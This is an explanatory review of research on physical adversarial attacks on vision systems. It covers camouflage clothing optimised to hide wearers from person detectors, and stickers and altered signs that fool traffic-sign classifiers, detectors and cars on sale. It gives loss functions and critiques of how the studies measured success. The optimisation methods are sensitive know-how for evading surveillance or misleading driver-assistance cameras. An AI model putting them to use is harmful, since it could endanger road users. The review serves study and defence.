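In principle, restricting a search to natural-looking patterns can lower but never raise the best score it can reach, because it rules out patterns that might have scored higher. But no search is perfect, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) suggests that object-like patterns lose less of their effect when printed and filmed. For *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated how natural patches looked on a scale from 1 to 7.

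A natural-looking patch still has the problem of turning. As Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, point out, one picture of a dog's head on a T-shirt looks normal, but a garment covered in dogs' heads does not. They chose camouflage because people already wear it all over. Their texture, AdvCaT, has a few fixed colours, and each colour has a set of control points on the cloth. The probability that a pixel x gets colour k is

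p_k(x) = w_k(x) / Σ over i of w_i(x), where w_i(x) = Σ over j of exp(−‖x − b_ij‖ / α)

Here b_ij is the position of the j-th control point of colour i. A pixel near a control point is likely to get that point's colour, and a smaller α makes the boundaries between colours sharper. The optimisation mainly moves the points, which changes the shapes of the coloured areas, but the cloth still looks like camouflage.

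The program renders the texture on a three-dimensional model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, from all sides and under varied lighting. It chooses a viewing angle more often if the detector still confidently detects the person from that angle. Pieces of a garment that are sewn together lie apart on the flat sheet of cloth, so bending the sheet to imitate movement could put colours from the back on the sleeves. Hu and colleagues therefore bend a second map, on which points that are neighbours on the body stay neighbours.

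AdvCaT is a set of textures optimised against YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR and printed on T-shirts and trousers. The AdvCaT paper reports that these clothes had high success rates in evading detection from multiple viewing angles. In a rating test, people found them much more natural than earlier adversarial clothes and nearly as natural as everyday ones.

### From single frames to whole videos

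Recent work has tested clothes under harder conditions, including with thermal cameras. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests them against detectors with added defences. Video is also a harder test than individual frames, because a detector can still find the wearer several times a second when the pattern works in nine frames out of ten.

In November 2025, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, presented a shirt, trousers and hat that they had optimised over whole walking sequences. The patterns started from photographs of real garments, and a simulator moved the cloth with the body, from light chiffon to stiff denim. The loss for a sequence is

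L_seq = Σ over t of w_t L(x_t), where w_t = exp(γ L(x_t)) / Σ over k of exp(γ L(x_k))

L(x_t) is the detector's confidence in the person in frame t, and γ is 2. In a two-frame sequence with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.83 and 0.17. The optimisation therefore gives the most weight to the frames in which the wearer is easiest to detect.

Zhou and colleagues count the attack as successful in a frame if the detector's confidence is below 0.3 or its box has an IoU of less than 0.1 with the person. They average the share of successful frames over all videos. A stricter measure, the non-detection rate, is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the person. In digital tests against YOLOv3, the clothes succeeded in 94.7% of frames and throughout 73.6% of videos. If failures were spread randomly, almost no 218-frame video would be free of them, so they must cluster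 in certain videos, perhaps those with unfavourable camera angles.

With real clothes, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, but it missed them throughout the whole video in only 19 of 48 videos (39.6%). Each video lasted about three seconds, so in most cases the detector found the wearer at least once in that time. Without the hat, the share of frames in which it missed the wearer fell to 61.7% and the share of whole videos to 12.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the head is a dominant cue for detecting people. Without the cloth simulator, the detector missed the wearer in 56.6% of frames and throughout only one of the 48 videos.

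Zhou and colleagues report no test with ordinary or random clothes. This is a serious omission because the camera looked down at about 65 degrees in the filmed tests, and that angle alone may well cause many of the misses. A person seen from above shows few of the usual cues. In the digital tests, the success rates of all the earlier methods rose with the angle. AdvCaT, for example, went from 21.0% at 40 degrees to 58.2% at 70 degrees. The angle can't explain the whole result, because the full outfit did about 30 points better than the version without the cloth simulator under the same camera.

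In *VFACamou* (June 2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues designed camouflage for people seen from drones. They argue that lowering the detector's "person" confidence is not enough if it still draws an accurate box around the body. Their detection loss is the largest overlap between the person and any "person" box above the confidence threshold. Varying the figure's size during optimisation, to imitate changes in altitude, raised the success rate in digital tests against Faster R-CNN from 59.0% to 93.0%. When they optimised the texture against YOLOv8 instead, the success rate on that detector was 66.9%.

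In the digital tests, an attack succeeds when the detector returns no "person" box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.1. In the physical test, a drone filmed one person in a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and the success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses that person. Yan and colleagues plot these rates for five detectors and describe them as strong, but report no comparison with ordinary or random clothes. With one wearer and no control, the footage doesn't show how much the pattern contributed beyond the effects of distance and viewing angle.

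### Camouflage with and without optimisation

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) describes camouflage made of small square tiles. The optimisation changes both the shapes inside the tiles and the tiles' arrangement on the garment, which allows finer local changes than AdvCaT's control points do. The abstract gives an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors but doesn't state which tests went into the average. Zhou and colleagues' figure for filmed frames is also 86.2%, by coincidence.

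*AdvTiles* includes a random camouflage with no optimisation as a control, which the other recent papers lack. The attack success rates below are from digital tests against YOLOv5 and equal 100% minus recall. "Tiled" means that the design repeats over the whole outfit.

| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 12.8% |
| 2019 patch, tiled | 62.1% |
| 2021 natural-looking patch, tiled | 66.7% |
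| AdvCaT | 73.6% |
| AdvTexture, tiled | 96.9% |
| AdvTiles | 97.5% |

Random camouflage and AdvTiles look like the same kind of clothing, but their success rates differ by 85 points. The random colours in the AdvTexture experiments were conspicuous but hid almost nobody. A strange appearance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to fool a detector. The patterns work because optimisation has found shapes and colours that the detector responds to, and these can appear in clothing that people find unremarkable.

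The effect of a natural look on success rates is less clear. AdvCaT did 23 points worse than the tiled AdvTexture, as expected if a restricted search finds weaker patterns. But AdvTiles is also camouflage and did as well as AdvTexture, and the natural-looking patch from 2021 did slightly better than the 2019 patch. These designs differ in much more than their appearance, so a direct measurement would run one method with and without the restriction and compare the success rates. *VFACamou* includes such a pair of runs, but reports only that the restriction raised the texture's colour similarity to its surroundings from 64% to 75%.

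The control also shows that test conditions can account for much of a high success rate. In a further digital comparison, random camouflage, the control, had a success rate of 16.8% at 3 m and 32.2% at 9 m. From the side it reached 49.3%, so the detector missed the figure in almost half the images without any attack. AdvCaT reached 65.2% at 3 m, far above the control, but 29.1% at 9 m, slightly below it. AdvTiles reached 60.8% at 9 m, about 29 points above the control.

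Wang and colleagues filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles hid the wearer from the detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. AdvCaT's success rate varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Including ordinary camouflage as a comparison makes this test better evidence than the physical tests of the other two recent designs.

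### The same clothes in rival tests

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers presenting their own attacks. They chose the detector, the distances and the definition of success, and their own design performed best overall in every comparison. Some of the papers also re-tested AdvTexture and AdvCaT in digital scenes, with very different results.

| Test | Detector | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Testers' own design |
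|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 80.7% | 40.8% | 94.7% |
| *VFACamou* | Faster R-CNN | 12.1% | 3.6% | 93.0% |
| *VFACamou* | YOLOv8 | 26.6% | 11.4% | 66.9% |
| *AdvTiles* | YOLOv5 | 96.9% (tiled) | 73.6% | 97.5% |

AdvCaT's success rate thus ranges from 3.6% to 73.6% across tests with different detectors and conditions. AdvCaT was effective in its original tests when viewed from near eye level, but Zhou and colleagues placed the camera far higher. The definition of success can matter just as much. In the *VFACamou* test on Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's rate was 12.1% when a box needed an IoU of only 0.1 with the person to count as a detection. The rate rose to 62.2% when the required IoU was 0.5, the value used in AdvTexture's original tests, because in about half the images the detector had drawn a "person" box that fit the wearer poorly.

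When Yan and colleagues optimised the textures against YOLOv8, a competing method called UV-Attack did better than theirs on five of the eight detectors. This contradicts their claim that their method consistently outperforms the others, including on detectors for which they did not optimise it.

Researchers have little reason to exaggerate how well a competitor's design works, so the high rates they report for other groups' designs are more convincing than the rates for their own. Zhou and colleagues found that AdvTexture hid the wearer in about 81% of frames. Wang and colleagues measured 97% for its tiled version and 74% for AdvCaT, against 13% for random camouflage. These results are good evidence that a pattern covering the whole garment can hide a simulated person from several detectors. The evidence from real clothes is weaker because the group that designed the clothes also ran each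 test. For comparison, the T-shirt tests included an ordinarily dressed companion in the frame, the AdvTexture tests used random-colour cloth, and the *AdvTiles* tests used ordinary camouflage.

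## Can stickers make a stop sign read as a speed limit sign?

A road sign is in some ways a simpler target than a person. It is flat and rigid, and stop signs in one country look much the same, so an attacker knows in advance what surface the pattern will cover. But changes are hard to disguise on a plain surface, and a camera in a moving car sees the sign from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, conference version 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all of their laboratory photographs.

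The classifier only received pictures cropped to the sign. Other researchers ran two detectors on the same signs, and both still identified them as stop signs. This started a dispute over how much a successful attack on a classifier shows about detectors.

### One set of stickers for many views

The method of Eykholt and colleagues, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change δ to the sign's surface that minimises

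λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E over xᵢ in X of [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*) ]

M is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else, so the background and the rest of the sign stay unchanged. The first term measures the size of the change inside the mask, and λ sets its weight. NPS is a printability score like the one later used for the cardboard patch. In the last term, f is the classifier, xᵢ is one picture of the sign from a collection X, and J is the loss for the label y\* that the attacker wants. Lowering J makes that label more probable on average over the collection. Tᵢ fits the stickers to each picture, so if the sign is rotated, the stickers rotate with it.

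Expectation over transformation also averages over many views, but it simulates them. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that simulation would miss some physical effects, so they photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different light. A program then applied random crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions to the photos.

Some of the masks were shaped like graffiti. People often see graffiti on signs and ignore it, so the stickers could be large enough for a camera to pick up without looking suspicious.

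### Finding the sensitive regions

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected how well an attack worked. They supposed that a sign has strong and weak features for the classifier, and they ran the optimisation twice to find the weak ones.

In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign, and the attack measured the size of the change by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Minimising this norm tends to produce a few large changes rather than many small ones. Suppose an attack has to move a classifier's score by 10, and each unit of change moves the score by 2 at one pixel and by 1 at another. Changing only the more sensitive pixel takes 5 units. Changing the two pixels by 4 and 2 units has the same effect but an L1 norm of 6, so the optimisation changes only the more sensitive pixel. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares,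 is 5 for the single change and about 4.5 for the shared one, so minimising it spreads the change across both pixels.

The first run therefore produced sparse changes, concentrated in the regions where they affected the classifier most. Eykholt and colleagues placed the mask over these regions and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm, which spread the changes over the area of the stickers.

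The first run gives a rough map of where changes to the sign do most to turn the classifier's answer from "Stop" into "Speed Limit 45". The map could be different for another classifier or intended label.

### Fifteen positions and a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. They trained LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a dataset of US road signs. It labelled 91% of the test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset, and it labelled 95.7% correctly. They had no German stop signs for their physical tests, so they replaced the stop signs in the German dataset with US ones.

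For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph. They took every tenth frame and cropped it to the sign. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attack was designed to produce and had correctly labelled an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

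| Sign and pattern | Classifier | Intended label | Laboratory | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-shaped stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |
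| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a probability of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". GTSRB-CNN predicted the intended label less often but more confidently, with a probability of 0.86 or higher in ten of the twelve photographs where it did so. The graffiti-shaped stickers failed only in photographs taken within 10 feet of the sign. In the four photographs where LISA-CNN did not classify the right-turn sign as a stop sign, it still gave the wrong label, which was "Added Lane", another warning sign, in three of them.

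The tests had no control with meaningless stickers of the same size. Such stickers might also cause both classifiers to make some mistakes, and a comparison with unaltered signs can't show how many. But there is no reason to expect meaningless stickers to produce one particular label out of 17, let alone from all 15 positions, so getting the intended label partly makes up for the missing control. The method also worked on other objects. With one sticker on a microwave oven, the standard classifier Inception v3 labelled it a phone in nine of ten photographs.

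### The same signs in front of detectors

Before the sticker results, Lu, Sibai and colleagues had already doubted that such attacks mattered for cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), they altered photographs of stop signs with three standard gradient attacks on YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At 0.5 m, YOLO found a stop sign in 65% of the photographs of unaltered prints and in 29% of those of prints altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

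The patterns made against YOLO had fine detail that faded with distance. Patterns made against a classifier were coarser, and one of them worked better from further away. It lowered the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works only over a small range of distances, so a car approaching a sign would read it correctly most of the time.

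None of the three attacks had optimised the pattern for more than one view. Days later, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented images that fooled a model from varied distances and angles. It also confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile, since one on a picture of a cat failed when the picture was enlarged by 0.2%. But the model OpenAI fooled, Inception v3, was again a classifier, not a detector.

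In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos of altered stop signs. Both detectors found all the altered signs in the photographs. In the videos, they detected signs with posters or stickers about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they thought the result too clear to need a statistical test.

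The result is convincing, but it combines two changes. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers against their own small classifiers, so using any other model, whether or not it was a detector, would have tested transfer. Both detectors were also trained on COCO, which has a label for stop signs but none for speed limit signs. They could have missed the stop sign or given it some other label, but they could not have labelled it a speed limit sign.

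### Why a cropped picture is an easier target

Lu and colleagues saw the cropping as the main weakness of the sticker experiments. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign by hand, and the classifiers took 32-by-32-pixel inputs. A sign 40 feet away therefore reached the classifier at about the same size and position as one 10 feet away, only with less detail. Cropping and resizing had removed much of the variation that the stickers seemed to withstand.

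A detector has to draw its own box around a sign, and the box rarely fits exactly. From one frame to the next, the sign may sit higher or further left in the box, or fill more of it. A pattern optimised on centred signs may not work for all of these positions and sizes. The 2019 cardboard patch had the same weakness when it was not centred on the body.

Detectors such as YOLO also use the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes. Lu and colleagues had already found in July that YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11% when they cropped 100 unaltered photographs to the sign. Cropping also changes how large the sign appears, so the missing background may not explain the whole drop. But the test suggests that YOLO recognizes a stop sign partly from its surroundings, which stickers on the sign can't change.

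Lastly, Lu and colleagues suggested that an attacker needs to change fewer pixels in a small image. Almost every pixel in a 32 by 32 crop shows part of the sign, whereas each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels. This reason is their least convincing, because a sticker covers the same share of the sign at any resolution.

Eykholt and colleagues tested one of these objections by repeating the abstract-sticker trial with randomly placed crops that still contained most of the sign. The share of pictures given the intended label fell from 100% to 70% for LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% for GTSRB-CNN. But LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them. The exact crop thus affected which wrong label the classifiers gave much more than whether they were wrong. Random crops imitate a detector's shifting boxes, but they don't restore the sign's surroundings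 or require the model to find the sign.

### Attacks designed for detectors

In December 2017 both groups reported physical attacks on detectors. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed a video in which YOLOv2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close. The short note gives no success rates.

The other attack came from Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four researchers who had doubted that it was possible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they optimised a stop sign's surface to lower Faster R-CNN's highest "stop sign" score, averaged over frames from many videos. In digital tests, the detector found an ordinary sign in all 110 frames, but found the sign in only 1 frame with one pattern and 10 with another.

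Printed versions did much worse. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found each printed sign and an ordinary one nearby.

| Printed pattern | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes, first design | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Large changes, second design | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme changes | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

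Only the extreme pattern had a clear effect. The altered signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones 20 inches, which should have made the altered signs easier to detect, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, even in digital tests.

Lu and colleagues needed only tiny changes to hide a sign in a single picture, but large ones to hide it across many views. When they blurred the images by halving the resolution and enlarging them again, Faster R-CNN found all ten signs with tiny changes but still missed at least 92 of the 110 with large ones. They suggested that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, while the large patterns contain shapes and colours that the detector recognises.

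The full account of the stickers for detectors followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLOv2. Their loss is the highest "stop sign" probability in any box:

J(x, y) = max over s, b of P(s, b, y, f(x))

Here s is a grid cell, b is a box in that cell, and y is the label "stop sign". A year later, Thys and colleagues used a maximum in the same way to hide people.

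In early trials, the pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. This supports the earlier objection that cropped pictures leave out shifts that occur when a detector views the whole scene. So Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random while optimising the pattern. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because their first patterns were speckled and lost their effect with distance.

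For the physical test, they started filming 30 feet from the sign and continued until it left the picture. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom. They optimised both designs against YOLOv2, then tested whether the same designs also worked against Faster R-CNN. The table gives the frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

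| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed an ordinary sign filmed in the same way, so the pattern may not have caused all of these misses. This is a particular concern for Faster R-CNN, which discarded every detection with a confidence below 80%. Even with that threshold, the stickers rarely worked on Faster R-CNN outdoors, just as small patterns failed in tests by Lu and colleagues.

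The stickers were weakest when part of the sign was out of frame, because one of the two rectangles could be missing from the image. The patterns also failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles. In these conditions the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the detector could still recognise the sign from those.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which aims to make a detector report an object that isn't there. They optimised a sticker first to raise YOLOv2's confidence that a box contained some object, and then to raise the probability it gave to "stop sign". In results they call preliminary, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, when several copies of the sticker were on an office wall or a cupboard.

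### A stop sign that becomes a person

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Since several of its candidate regions can cover the same sign, ShapeShifter pushes them all towards the wrong label at once:

minimise E over x, t of [ (1/m) Σ over i of L(F(rᵢ), y′) ] + c‖x′ − x₀‖²

The altered sign x′ appears on a random background x after a random change t of size, angle and position. The detector's first stage proposes m regions, and L(F(rᵢ), y′) is the loss for the attacker's target label y′ in region rᵢ. The last term keeps the altered sign close to the original x₀, and a smaller c allows more visible changes.

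The detector discards overlapping regions in a step that has no usable gradient. For each update of the pattern, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and followed the gradient through the second stage only. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions. Faster R-CNN labelled one sign "person" in 13 of the 15 photographs (87%) and detected nothing in another. A sign meant to be read as a sports ball got that label in six photographs (40%) and "cake" in eight more, so it avoided the stop sign label as often as the "person" sign did. A third sign, with no chosen label, succeeded in 11 photographs, mostly because it was labelled "clock". Less conspicuous versions did far worse, with the "person" version getting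 its intended label in only two of 15 photographs.

For the drive-by test, Chen and colleagues set up a real stop sign next to each altered one in a car park and filmed both from a car moving at 5 to 15 mph. They counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%.

| Altered sign | Frames | Found as a stop sign | Given another label | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
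| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No chosen label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. Distance, light and motion were the same for both signs, which makes this test the strongest evidence in the dispute. The test did not include a sign with an unoptimised pattern, but other images give some idea of how ordinary damage affects detection. Chen and colleagues show four stop signs from COCO with features such as graffiti, stickers, foreign text or a covering of snow or dirt, and the detector found all of them, three with 99% confidence.

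The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven others on the indoor photographs, and six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign with no chosen label. Results for the "person" sign varied more, with one version of Faster R-CNN recognising it as a stop sign in only one photograph and another in all 15. Detectors of the same general design can therefore differ greatly in which patterns fool them.

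### What each side had right

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the YOLOv2 sticker attack for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* because they could not obtain the original code. In the original outdoor set-up, their version hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the published 63.5%.

Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, but a car drives past a sign at the side of the road. Wang and colleagues then filmed along the road and measured how often YOLOv2 found the sign at each distance.

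| Distance | Ordinary sign | Sign with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The stickers had a large effect only within 5 m. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2%, the average share of misses over nine distance ranges. By the same measure, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so nearly all of the apparent success comes from the detector's short range.

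Wang and colleagues had similar results with a pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which tested hiding and appearing attacks on newer detectors. At 15 to 20 m, YOLOv3 found the ordinary sign in every frame and the altered one in 90.4% of frames. The pattern for Faster R-CNN had an overall success rate of only 5.2%, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used a differently trained copy of that detector.

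Lu and colleagues were right that the sticker experiments had not shown an attack on a detector. The stickers made a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45", but that classifier received the sign already cropped, and the stickers did not fool the detectors YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Later work also supported two of their reasons. Patterns for detectors had to withstand shifts in position, and those that worked across many views were large and visible.

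But a detector's search for its own boxes only made attacks harder and did not prevent them. Lu and colleagues had left that possibility open, and three of them helped to confirm it. Once researchers optimised patterns against the detector itself, Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled a readable stop sign in almost every frame while detecting the real one beside it. None of these attacks made a detector report a speed limit sign. The detectors missed the stop sign or labelled it as a person, ball, cake or clock, which are among the objects they had learned from COCO.

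## Do attacks on road signs work against cars on sale?

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows them on the dashboard. The stop sign experiments attacked research models instead, and the researchers usually knew those models' weights. Carmakers don't publish their models' weights, so an attacker has to optimise a pattern against another model and rely on it transferring to the one in the car.

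*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) is the first large test of these attacks on cars that people can buy. Ningfei Wang, who also led the 2023 re-test of the stop sign stickers, ran the test with colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. They reproduced three published attacks and tried them on four vehicle models from leading US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Some attacks aimed to hide a real sign, and others to make the car detect a sign that wasn't there.

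Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Two out of 30 is 6.67%, so the two that worked must have worked every time. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular car, because each attack either always succeeded or always failed.

In its press release, UC Irvine (2025) focused on the successes, announcing that cheap printed stickers could hide signs from some cars and make others detect signs that didn't exist.

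### A car that remembers the sign

The Irvine researchers think one major reason for the low success rate is a design they call spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems. The car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has driven past, even if the camera stops detecting it. A hiding attack therefore has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack may need to work only once, because the car then keeps the false sign in memory too. This adds to the advantage appearing attacks already have within a single image.

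Suppose that the car has n moments at which it could detect the sign, that the attack works at moment i with probability pᵢ, and that the outcomes are independent. Then

P(sign hidden throughout) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(false sign detected at least once) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 20 moments and the same probability at each, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success at each moment | Hiding attack works throughout | Appearing attack works at least once |
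|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 82% | practically 100% |

When a car remembers signs it has already detected, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time fails on most approaches, while an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time usually succeeds. Wang told UC Irvine that this memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

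The independence assumption is strong, because consecutive video frames look much alike and a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If the outcome were the same at all 20 moments of an approach, the 90% hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches instead of 12%, and the 10% appearing attack would succeed on 10%. The true values probably lie between those for independent frames and those for identical outcomes.

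The example also assumes that the car remembers a sign after a single detection. If the car required two detections in a row, the 10% appearing attack would succeed on about 16% of approaches and the 90% hiding attack on about 84%, so the hiding attack would now have the advantage. An outsider can't work out how much memory helps or harms without knowing the particular car's rule.

Distance also matters, because a car usually has its first chance to detect a sign from far away. In the 2023 re-test, the stickers had a large effect only at close range, so a car that stores the signs it detects would probably have stored the sign before the stickers had much effect.

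The Irvine researchers reassessed the published attacks using new measures of success that include the effect of memory. The success rates of some attacks fell to 6.6% or less, even in white-box settings. Nobody outside the carmakers has white-box access to a commercial system, so these figures come from research models combined with a calculated memory effect. They suggest that memory alone can defeat some hiding attacks that look strong when researchers measure success frame by frame.

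### Memory or poor transfer?

Memory can't explain all the results. One of the four car models resisted every attack although it showed no sign of having a memory, and an attack fooled another that did have one. At least for the first car, the more likely explanation is that patterns optimised against research detectors didn't work on the carmaker's detector.

Some of these patterns transferred poorly to other detectors in later digital tests. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-tested a pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* that is meant to make a detector report a stop sign. It succeeded in 98.6% of images on YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven other detectors, with an average of about 5%. Memory doesn't explain the low rates, because none of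 these detectors had any, and it would have helped this kind of attack.

A carmaker's system may also differ from a research detector in its camera, its training images and the checks it makes before it displays a sign. The Irvine test measured only the combined effect of any such differences, because the researchers could see what the car reported but not why. The test is strong evidence that the three attacks, as tested, rarely work on these cars, but much weaker evidence about the model inside each car.

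### A test track in the Negev desert

An earlier test on a single car had a much higher success rate than the Irvine study. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They worked at Harman International, which supplies electronics to carmakers, and tested the signs on a track in the Negev desert.

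They used their own classifier to optimise the patterns, and restricted the changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage. But they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool a system they knew nothing about, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 m away at various angles. A second classifier then labelled the photographs.

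For each candidate, the researchers calculated the share of camera positions from which the second classifier misread the altered sign, counting only positions from which it read the ordinary sign correctly. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9. The researchers chose the signs to print from these, partly by score and partly by how visible the changes were.

They placed the printed signs around the track with some ordinary ones, drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what the car's system reported. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and those did so on almost every lap. As in the Irvine test, each pattern had a consistent effect on a given car, but the effect varied between patterns.

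The 40% counts only signs that had already done well against another classifier. Even if all 100 high-scoring signs had been printed and 40 had worked, that would be less than 3% of the original 1,500, although some of the rejected signs might have worked too. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the low rate in the Irvine study. It shows that an attacker who can try many patterns, and needs only one to work, has a much better chance than the average suggests.

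The two studies also measured different things. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car didn't react to the altered sign, because they considered it reasonable to ignore a suspicious sign, though the same outcome would be a success in a test of hiding attacks. They counted an attack as a success when the system froze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected and couldn't explain. They give no error rate for the ordinary signs on the track, so it is unclear how often the car made mistakes without an attack.

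Memory may protect a car less when an attack makes it misread a speed limit than when the attack hides a sign. If the car reads 30 as 80 when it first detects the sign, it might store the wrong number. The 2019 test didn't cover this.

### Making cars report signs that are not there

Memory should make appearing attacks easier, so they are a natural next step for attackers. Ma and colleagues presented one, DiffSign, in November 2025. Two of them, Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, also worked on the Irvine study, so the new test isn't fully independent of it.

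DiffSign uses a diffusion model to generate a picture from a text description, such as a stop sign with a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". It then adjusts the picture until YOLOv5 detects a stop sign in it, while a second loss keeps the picture close to the part of the description that an ordinary sign lacks, here the ghost. In a study with 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of ordinary signs.

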